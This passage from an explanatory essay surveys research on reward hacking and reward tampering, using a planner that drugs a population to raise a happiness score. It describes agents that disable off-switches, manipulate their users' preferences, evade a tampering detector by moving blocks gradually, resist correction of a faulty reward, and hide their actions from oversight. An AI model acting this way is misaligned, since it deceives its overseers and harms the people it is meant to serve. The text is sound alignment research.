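RLHF usually includes a different restraint. Developers train the model to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times its KL divergence from the original model. The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × exp(R(a)/β), where D(a) is the action's probability under the original model and R(a) is its reward. High-reward actions therefore become more likely, with no fixed limit on how much more likely.

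For the same five plans, the chance of drugging people depends sharply on β:

| β | Chance of drugging |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

The chance of choosing the drug also depends on how highly it scores. If the scale had no upper limit and the drug scored 20 instead of 9.5, a system with β at 0.5 would choose it almost every time. A quantilizer would be no more likely to choose it, because it uses scores only to rank the plans.

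KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one terrible action has become much more likely. A system that copies ordinary planners 99 per cent of the time and drugs people the other 1 per cent has a KL divergence of only 0.08, even though it is about 10,000 times more likely to drug people than ordinary planners are. The quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a higher divergence, 4.6, but drugs people a hundred times less often than that system.

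Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem about this weakness. If the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A policy can behave normally 99 per cent of the time and otherwise choose only actions whose error exceeds 1,000. This adds about 20 points to the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead chooses actions with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, it gains the same 20 points at a divergence of about 0.001. Since the error is unrelated to the benefit, the extra reward brings no extra benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

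The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the benefit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true benefit grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that would exploit one reward model. Using the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of a few hundredths of a point, so that model did not have the heavy tail the theorem requires. But Gao and colleagues had seen over-optimisation in practice. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors are not independent of quality.

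If the errors are heavy-tailed, a satisficer that picks at random among all actions above a very high threshold does barely better, on average, than ordinary behaviour. The same is true of a quantilizer with a very small q.

A happiness survey with a maximum score of 10 has no heavy tail, so the theorem does not apply to it. But a bounded score does not prevent drugging if β is too small, as the table shows.

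### Comparing situations as well as actions

A KL penalty in RLHF compares the actions two policies take in the situations they meet, but a small difference in actions can lead to a very different world. Suppose a waterworks controller makes 1,000 routine decisions and in one of them adds a long-lasting sedative, which an ordinary operator would do one time in a million. The KL divergence averages only about 0.014 per decision, yet the population goes from almost never sedated to almost always sedated.

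In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how much of its time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence. To calculate χ² divergence, one divides each situation and action's new share of time by its share under ordinary behaviour, subtracts one and squares the result, then averages these squares, weighting each by its ordinary share. If something used to happen one time in a million and now always happens, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the χ² divergence is about a million.

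The reason for choosing χ² appears in a short calculation. Rescale the score S and the true reward T so that, under ordinary behaviour, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. Then S = rT + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is an error uncorrelated with T. A new policy can raise the average of Z by at most √χ². Its average true reward is therefore at least

(S − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

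where S is now the policy's average score. If the designers maximise this quantity and it comes out positive, the true reward has improved.

In the earlier search example, the correlation was 0.70 and drugging was one policy in 10,000. Always drugging people raises S by about 5.6, but the subtracted term is about 71, so the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects many other choices. Picking at random from the top tenth of policies raises S by 1.75, but the subtracted term is 2.1, so the rule guarantees no improvement, even though the true reward would rise by about 1.2. For a random pick from the top half, it guarantees an improvement of about 0.12.

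Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF. In all four, penalising occupancy led to better true reward than penalising actions. Results generally depended less on the strength of the penalty with χ² than with KL. In some environments, they struggled to find any action penalty that both prevented reward hacking and left room for improvement.

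Later work has found cases where their approach also fails. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a rival method, trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and an ideal policy in each of four small gridworlds, then tested whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the ideal policy first. With a χ² penalty and one way of choosing actions, some strength worked in every run of one gridworld but in no run of the other three. With another way of choosing actions, some strength worked in 60, 40, 30 and 0 per cent of runs across the four gridworlds.

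Compared with doing nothing, the drug raises the happiness score 4.5 times as much as the public services do. A penalty proportional to the departure from ordinary behaviour can therefore put the services first only if the drug departs more than 4.5 times as far as they do. That is plausible for mass drugging, but much less so for a quiet change to the survey sample, which may depart from routine less than an ambitious health programme does.

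*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a version that optimizes performance under the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but its own method balanced reward and variety better without one.

### Penalising impact

Drugging a nation is both unusual and a very large change. An *impact measure* penalises the system for changing the world more than its task requires. The designers still don't have to mention drugs, and they can do without a record of ordinary behaviour, but they need a way to measure change and a *baseline*, the world they compare the result with.

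Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It measures how easily the system could still bring about each possible state of the world. If a state is n steps away, its reachability is γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, and a state that the system can no longer reach has a reachability of zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. If γ is 0.99 per day and a drug takes 30 days to wear off, a state in which everyone is sober keeps a reachability of 0.74, so the loss is 0.26. Permanent electrodes make that state unreachable, so the loss is 1. The penalty for a reversible drug is therefore fairly small, and the lack of consent adds nothing to it.

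Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which looks at what the system could achieve. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, often at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the system could do at goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal, and let ∅ mean doing nothing for one step. The system's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

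where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because a system that suddenly becomes able to do far more may be acquiring power.

Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, with these invented values:

| What the system could achieve | After doing nothing | After the public services | After drugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a bridge built | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Keep the trains running | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
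| Get people to sign anything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Keep people sober | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The changes add up to 0.1 for the public services and 2.6 for the drug. Dividing by 2.7, the total in the first column, gives penalties of 0.04λ and 0.96λ. For a single decision, any λ between about 2.3 and 16 makes the public services the best choice. With a smaller λ the system drugs people, and with a larger one it does nothing.

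The result depends on which goals are on the list. A milder drug might leave people able to build bridges and run trains but slightly more willing to sign things, raising that value from 0.1 to 0.2. If the list didn't include sobriety, this drug would get the same penalty as the public services. A very long list of random goals makes such an omission less likely, but the system then has to estimate its ability to achieve each one.

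### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, an agent taking the shortest route to the goal would push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. AUP agents took a longer route that left the box movable. In another, an agent could disable its off-switch and keep collecting reward. AUP agents left the switch alone. The switch was disabled by a version of AUP that penalised only losses of ability, and by an agent using relative reachability.

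Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers experiments in SafeLife, which has larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Agents had to build or remove certain patterns without wrecking others. A penalty based on just one randomly generated auxiliary goal prevented many of the side effects, with a modest drop in performance. This is encouraging because nobody told the agents which patterns mattered. But the worlds contained no people, and a side effect was easy to define as a disturbed pattern.

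### Which world to compare with

The choice of baseline has caused much of the trouble with impact measures. If the baseline is the world as it was when the system started, the penalty covers every later change, including changes that people make. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried food to a person who was about to eat it, and an agent with this baseline took the food off the belt. A national planner might similarly stop people from moving house or founding companies.

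The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. That removes the reason to interfere with other people, but it can reward the system for undoing its own good work. In a test of this, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. With this baseline, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, a health system might cure patients and then let them die of something else.

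The formula for AUP above uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. AUP with this baseline passed both conveyor-belt tests, but the baseline includes whatever the system has already changed. Once electrodes are in place, the system is penalised for removing them but not for leaving them in. The penalty for the original change also applies only once, while the system collects the higher survey score every month afterwards. Over ten years of monthly surveys, λ would have to be about 120 times larger to deter it than for a single survey.

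A system may also get around the penalty by having something else act for it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, pointed out that an AUP agent could build a second machine that would pursue the goal and keep the agent's own abilities unchanged. Because the penalty depends on changes in those abilities, it would stay low however much the second machine changed the world.

Even a well-measured penalty applies to welcome changes. Suppose that eradicating a common disease would raise the score to 8.0. Making millions of people healthier would also change the system's abilities nearly as much as the drug does, for a penalty of 0.9λ. The system would eradicate the disease only if λ were below about 1.3, but stopping the drugging takes a λ of 2.3. No setting allows the cure and prevents the drug, because the penalty depends on how much would change, not on whether anyone wants the change.

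## Can a system learn what people want if it can change what they want?

A system that learned what people want could tell a welcome cure from a mass drugging, which an impact penalty cannot do. One proposal is for the system to treat its stated reward as evidence about the intended objective and remain unsure about everything that evidence leaves open. But a system that can drug a population can also change the wishes it is supposed to learn.

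### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be dirt and grass, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava. When the robot encounters lava, its software gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

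In *inverse reward design*, the robot infers what Alice probably meant from the reward she wrote. It assumes that she chose a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. For each candidate objective w, the chance that she would write a particular reward is proportional to exp(β × V). V is how well a robot following that reward would do in those places, judged by w, and β is how skilled the robot assumes she is. Because those places contain no lava, an objective that penalises lava heavily explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward, although it learns a lot about grass.

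The researchers tested this in small grid worlds, with lava on 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps and none in the training maps. Robots that combined the inference with cautious planning fell into lava less often than literal ones, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the cautious ones because drawing inferences from terrain that was already sorted made it harder to work out what to be unsure about.

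The designers of the happiness score were presumably thinking of parks, clinics and wage subsidies. None of these involves drugging anyone, so the designers would have written the same score whether they cared only about the answers or would be horrified by drugging. Suppose the system thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they cared only about the answers and a 10 per cent chance that they would be horrified.

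| Action | Value if only answers matter | Value if drugging is a disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug people | 9.5 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Best public services | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.40 |
| Ask first, then do the better of the two | 9.4 | 7.3 | 9.19 |

Asking loses 0.1 points in this example. If asking is impossible, a system that maximises the average reward will drug people despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single, averaged reward, so the uncertainty makes no difference. Their robot instead chose the plan with the best worst case, which in this example is the public services.

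Worst-case planning also has a drawback, because the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would steer around an unexpected pot of gold, and a national planner might reject a new vaccine. The system can avoid this problem by asking the user what they want. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system starts from the written reward and then asks the user about the situations it is least sure of. Designers can also write separate rewards for several environments and let the system combine them, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes. That would reduce the uncertainty about drugging only if one of the environments included a drug.

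The method also needs a list of candidate objectives that includes something close to the right one. If every candidate rewarded only survey answers, the system would have no uncertainty about whether to drug people and no reason to ask.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share an objective, but only the person knows what it is. Part of the machine's job is to ask. It starts with a range of guesses about the objective and revises them based on what the person says and does. Hadfield-Menell and others set out this idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

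In the example above, such a machine would ask before drugging anyone because it expects to gain more from the answer than the 0.1 points it loses by asking. It would stop asking once it was more than about 98.6 per cent sure that only the survey answers mattered. The protection therefore lasts only while the machine is uncertain enough to ask, and a machine with a mistaken picture of how people behave can become sure for bad reasons.

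### The heroin model

In Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an AI can either inject a person with heroin or leave him alone. Afterwards the person could seek heroin or avoid it, strongly or mildly, or be indifferent. In the model, he will mildly avoid heroin if the AI leaves him alone and desperately seek it if the AI injects him.

The AI doesn't know the person's preferences, so it considers many possibilities. Some are simple, such as disliking heroin whatever happens. Others depend on what the AI does, such as loving heroin after an injection and disliking it otherwise. Armstrong also has the AI assume that the person is rational and always acts on his preferences.

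The table uses invented numbers for three of these possibilities. Satisfying a strong preference scores 2 points, satisfying a mild one scores 1, and frustrating a mild one scores −1.

| Possible preferences | Chance before data | Chance after data | Value of injecting | Value of leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly dislikes heroin | 75% | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Mildly likes heroin | 20% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
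| Loves it if injected, mildly dislikes it if not | 5% | 100% | 2 | 1 |

With little data, the AI expects −0.45 from injecting him and 0.60 from leaving him alone, so it leaves him alone. Then it learns exactly how he would behave in either case. Only the third possibility fits both his avoidance and his craving. Injecting him is now worth 2 and leaving him alone is worth 1, so the AI injects him.

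The AI's predictions are now perfect, but it behaves worse than when it knew almost nothing. Its mistake is to assume that the person is rational. An injection overrides what he wants, so his craving afterwards is no evidence that the injection served him. More observation can't reveal the mistake, because a rational person with complicated enough preferences might do anything. The AI treats his preferences as a fixed fact to discover, without setting out to manipulate anyone.

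One reader made the good objection that the person never chooses whether the AI injects him, so his behaviour doesn't show how he would compare the two outcomes. After an injection, he would crave heroin in the same way whether the injection's value to him was 2 points or −1,000. The reader suggested checking whether he tries to get or avoid the injection. Armstrong replied that he had designed the model for an AI that estimates the size of a reward from how hard people seek it. The reader answered that the craving might equally show that going without heroin had become unbearable, and Armstrong accepted the point.

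The objection weakens the prediction that such an AI *will* inject people. It also strengthens the case against relying on behavioural data, because the AI's choice depends on its initial assumptions about how to compare the two outcomes. Watching for resistance would help if the drug were injected, but people can't resist a drug they don't know is in their water supply.

### Why more data does not correct the model

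*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises the problem. An observer sees only a person's behaviour, which the paper treats as the product of a reward (what she wants) and a *planner* (how she turns her wants into actions, including all her biases).

Suppose a woman refuses heroin every time someone offers it. She may dislike it and choose sensibly, love it and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing and simply behave this way. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her can't show which is true. If the observer assumes nothing about her planner, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, then her behaviour rules out no possible reward. For any course of action, there is then some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

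When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for theories of what a person wants. A theory that she wants nothing is simpler than a realistic one, which has to describe her many biases. Reversing both her wants and the planner that turns them into actions adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so a theory that gets her wishes exactly backwards is about as simple as the truth. Part of this argument is informal, and what counts as simple depends on the language of the description.

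People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Designers could try to give a machine the same assumptions. They could also study how a person reaches a decision, since two people may make the same bet at poker, one to win money and the other to lose it to someone she wants to flatter.

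Language models have presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, which makes the problem less hopeless than it looked in 2017. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work at Google DeepMind and Berkeley, Dragan (2024) accepts that models can increasingly predict what people would object to, but finds it much harder to turn that knowledge into the goal of training. In one of her examples, a model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too costly. It answered no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no.

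Developers therefore still rely on people's feedback, and Dragan's main concern is that this feedback is systematically wrong. Someone with an addiction may want to be free of it but still give a higher rating in the moment to an assistant that encourages it. A learner that takes the ratings at face value will infer that the person wants encouragement. Keeping a range of possible rewards, as in inverse reward design, helps when a learner has picked up a coincidental pattern, such as an apparent liking for emojis, but Dragan warns that it doesn't help when the feedback is biased.

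Suppose ratings of a harmful suggestion are 2 points too high on average and also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging 10,000 ratings reduces the random error to 0.03 points but does not change the 2-point bias. The learner becomes almost certain of a wrong answer, so it would no longer have a reason to ask in an assistance game.

Dragan also has her own version of the drugging example. A reward model learns to value happiness as people experience it, and later science allows for glasses that make the world look wonderful. The training data contained no such glasses, so a learner that remained uncertain could still ask about them. She adds that people might want the glasses.

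### Whose preferences count?

Even a system that could tell exactly what people want would have to decide whether to follow what they want now or what they wanted at some other time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant can't respect both her earlier wish and her present one.

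One extension of the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning gives the person a changeable state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of an action, written R_θ, depends on this state, so the same action can be good by the standard of one θ and bad by that of another. The designer then has to choose which θ to use when judging each step.

Many recommender systems in effect use a person's current preferences, θ, because they count each click as it happens. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead gets a higher total score by converting him. They also prove a more general result. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after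 reaching the second. If the second set allows a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Designers could choose a fixed standard instead. The table applies four such standards to drugging, treatment for addiction and compulsory schooling, on the assumption that in each case the person objects beforehand, would have kept objecting if left alone, and is glad afterwards.

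| Whose preferences count | Drugging | Treatment | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those before the change | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Those after the change | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Those that would have arisen undisturbed | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Those the person would endorse on reflection | Probably forbid | Probably allow | Probably allow |

The first three rules can't distinguish drugging from schooling, because the two have the same structure under these assumptions. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. Telling such cases apart requires a judgement, not contained in the numbers, about which changes are legitimate.

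Judging by earlier preferences can also trap people in those preferences. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a man with unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging those habits, which he might otherwise have come to question. If he did recover, the chatbot could get a higher reward by undoing his recovery. Judging by later preferences, however, lets a system do anything to people as long as they end up approving. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

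Optimizing for the preferences people would have developed without the system's influence avoids both problems, but it makes the system useless when its purpose is to influence people. It would not help someone stop drinking if he would never have stopped without help. Those preferences may also be bad, for example if a person's friends would have drawn him into a violent movement anyway.

Reflection gives the most attractive answers in the table, but somebody has to find out what each person would endorse, and how they guide the reflection may affect the result. Even a correct answer can make the person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. If he endorses the ambition on reflection, the system will make him a poet and keep him at it even after he wants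 to stop.

The researchers themselves suggest that the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no system at all. This would block the drugging, since people as they are now would object. But it also lets the addicted version of a patient veto his treatment, and in Bob's case it doesn't permit the system to do anything.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct rule. They take some comfort in the fact that people can help friends whose preferences are changing without having such a rule. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system already knows everyone's preferences. A real system would have to learn them, so it would also face the heroin problem.

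### Hibbard's repair

Hibbard arrived at one of these rules while fixing his own proposal. His later design calculates value from three separate histories instead of one, so the people who judge an outcome don't have to be the people living in it. For example, people today might rate a drugged future 2 out of 10, while the people living in it would rate it 9.5. If the system uses the ratings of today's people, it gains nothing by drugging them later, because their rating stays at 2.

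This removes the reward for making people easier to satisfy, which was the error Hibbard had found in his 2001 plan. But today's values may be poor ones. Judges from 1800 might have given a lower score to a future in which women vote. Designers could update the judges from time to time, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people whom a system has already changed may ask to stay as they are. Hibbard himself thought a proposal as complex as his was likely to contain errors.

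### Rewards tuned by satisfaction

A prominent recent plan, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), gives the present user's verdict the highest priority. Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect future agents to learn mainly by acting in the world. They want to reward agents for the measured consequences of their actions instead of an expert's opinion of a proposed action. For example, a health assistant's reward might be based on the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results.

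No single measure would suit every user, so they suggest a neural network that chooses and combines the measures. For example, when a user asks to get fitter, the network turns her heart rate, sleep and steps into a score. She also reports how satisfied she is, which corrects the network when it has picked the wrong measures. The agent optimises the measures from day to day, while the system as a whole optimises her feedback. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* describes a more limited version for recommender systems, in which surveys record how satisfied some users are and a model estimates it for the others.

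The plan has advantages. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe, and a small amount of feedback could correct a lot of automatic learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton also think agents acting in the world could learn to notice unintended consequences and adjust.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, argues in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), that a capable agent could raise a user's fitness score by forcing her to exercise endlessly or by attaching her step counter to a paint shaker. It could also increase her recorded sleep by drugging her.

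She would complain about the step counter, and the network would adjust. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today and will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and work around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Her satisfaction is no independent check at that point, because the whole system optimises it, and an agent that can change how satisfied she feels can raise it without making her fit.

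A trained agent that had come to value its user's health might refuse to drug her even for a higher score. Byrnes observes that many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be intensely rewarding, and that some alcoholics take disulfiram to help them stay away from drink. They act on values they have already learned, not on the reward they would get, and a trained agent might do the same. Byrnes offers the example as a warning, because an agent that had learned bad values could also resist its programmers' attempts to change them.

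He limits the most pessimistic part of his argument to agents whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Today's language models first learn by imitating human writing, and he counts their apparent kindness as some evidence of good behaviour. The agents Silver and Sutton describe would not start with that imitation. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls for research into which rewards, if any, would make such an agent care about people for their own sake.

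## Can a system be given no reason to act on people's minds?

Nobody yet knows how to make a system care about people, but designers may be able to build its objective so that it gains nothing by drugging them or otherwise changing their minds. This could work even if the system knew how to drug a population and had a poor idea of what people want.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, identify a system's incentives by drawing a diagram of its decision, its reward and whatever lies between them, with arrows from causes to effects. In the drugging example, arrows run from the system's action to people's mood, from their mood to their answers, and from their answers to the reward. The system can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the action to the reward, as mood does. If the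 drug also damages people's livers, but the damage doesn't affect their answers, the system has no reason to cause or prevent it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that an arrow in a diagram means only that one thing *may* affect another. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists.

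To remove the incentive to drug people, the designers have to cut every path that runs through mood. This also removes the incentive to provide good public services, which raise the score by improving people's mood. The designers could instead add people's circumstances to the diagram and cut only the direct arrow from action to mood, but the system would still have an incentive to put a sedative in the water supply, because that counts as a circumstance too. The designers would then have to sort circumstances into legitimate and illegitimate ones, which is much like listing forbidden plans.

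### Judging the future by today's scorer

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into tampering with the reward function, which is the rule that turns information into a reward, and tampering with the information that the rule receives. A planner that edits the survey office's program tampers with the function, while one that drugs the respondents tampers with the information, if their answers are supposed to measure how well they live.

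*Current-reward-function optimisation* deals with changes to the scoring rule. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the rule in force then. An ordinary agent deciding at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over all later times. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every later state by the rule in force when it makes the decision.

Suppose the system could edit the program so that it always outputs 10. An ordinary agent expects a score of 10 every month after the edit. The modified agent applies today's rule to the same future, in which people's answers still average 6.8, so it expects 6.8 and gains nothing from the edit. But drugging people would still raise its expected score, because today's rule averages their answers and drugged people answer 9.5.

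The design also affects whether people can correct the system. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the rule, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it does if it plans perfectly |
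|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the rule to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses today's rule and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, collects rocks |
| Uses today's rule and ignores later changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the tiles alone, collects diamonds |

An agent that accounts for later changes to its faulty rule protects the rule, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if it would follow today's rule forever, so it has no reason to resist or seek correction. But it may act inconsistently, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area for a while and then pushing them out again to make room for diamonds. A national planner built this way could waste a great deal of money.

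These results come from analysing diagrams and depend on assumptions, such as that the rule affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If ministries changed their behaviour in response to a published formula, the system could have a reason to alter the formula.

To address tampering with information, Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the system's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A planner that had sedated the country would presumably believe that people were sedated, however happy they said they were. Somebody would still have to write a rule that interpreted those beliefs correctly and gave sedation a low score, and Everitt and colleagues leave open the problem of specifying a good reward.

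### Asking about an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from a personal assistant that is supposed to be useful and learns from its user's satisfaction. It might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Their remedy is to separate what the system does from what it asks about. In each situation s, the system draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one of them and asks a person to rate the other, k. The rating d then changes the policy's parameters θ:

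θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the size of the step, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the action that the person rated more likely, whatever the system did in the meantime.

Suppose a planner chooses between drugging people and improving public services, and starts by picking each half the time. Sober people rate drugging 0 and improving services 4. The drug adds 5 points to every rating a drugged person gives.

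| What people rate | Average rating of drugging | Average rating of the services |
|---|---|---|
| The action just carried out | 5 | 4 |
| An independently drawn action | 2.5 | 6.5 |

If people rate what the planner has just done, drugging scores higher because they are drugged when they rate it. With *decoupled approval*, the extra points go to both options equally often, so the services still score 4 points higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that this result holds in general, provided tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

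They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
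| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it, and the score was about 7 per cent lower than with secure feedback. But most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time, which alone cut tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. The detector did badly because the agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. The same detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it.

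The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, so this overseer was unusually well informed. *REALab* (2020) also acknowledges that its test environment offers few ways to tamper compared with the real world, and that the blocks are less involved in the task than people usually are. Almost everything a happiness planner does affects the people who rate it.

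The proof's assumption about tampering is also doubtful for drugs, because they can change people's opinion of drugging in particular. Suppose that drugged people rate drugging 10 and the services 1. The averages are then 5 for drugging and 2.5 for the services, so the planner learns to drug people even with decoupled approval. If it had started by choosing the drug less than about 31 per cent of the time, the sober ratings would have outweighed the drugged ones. A drug that lasted for years would remove this protection, because every rating after a single dose would come from a drugged person.

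### Computing the reward as if mood had not changed

Designers can also change how the system calculates the reward, so that the system's effects on mood don't count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Their examples include political beliefs, and mood seems to qualify too.

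Let Z be the delicate part, and let Z(ā) be the course it would take if the system chose a harmless default action ā. The system then picks the action a that maximises

U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the reward that a would bring if Z followed its undisturbed course. In the drugging example, people's undisturbed mood produces an average answer of 6.8. The drug raises the score only through mood, so the system computes a score of 6.8 for it and gains nothing.

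The public services earn nothing either, for the same reason. The table gives each plan's gain over doing nothing.

| How the system computes the reward | Edit the program | Drug people | Improve services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Today's scoring rule | 0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Mood on its undisturbed course | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both changes, the system has no reason to do anything, including drugging people. A path-specific objective is useful only if the designers also want something that doesn't depend on mood, such as shorter hospital queues. They could reward the system for shortening queues and hope this made people happier, but they would no longer be rewarding it for happiness.

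Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent that treats his position as delicate computes its reward as if he were still on the path, so it goes the long way and gives up nine points. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. A planner designed this way would not drug people, but it might take advantage of a population that somebody else had drugged.

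Designers have to estimate the undisturbed course of people's mood, because it never happens. They can simulate a default policy they trust, write a rule for how mood usually changes, or assume it stays at its present value. A poor estimate doesn't restore the incentive to influence people's minds, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does, but it can lead to poor plans. If a recession has lowered the average answer to 5.5 and the system still assumes 6.8, it will probably provide too little counselling.

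A second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop the drift in their tastes. It did not noticeably harm the accuracy of the recommendations, and it added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the service chose articles at random.

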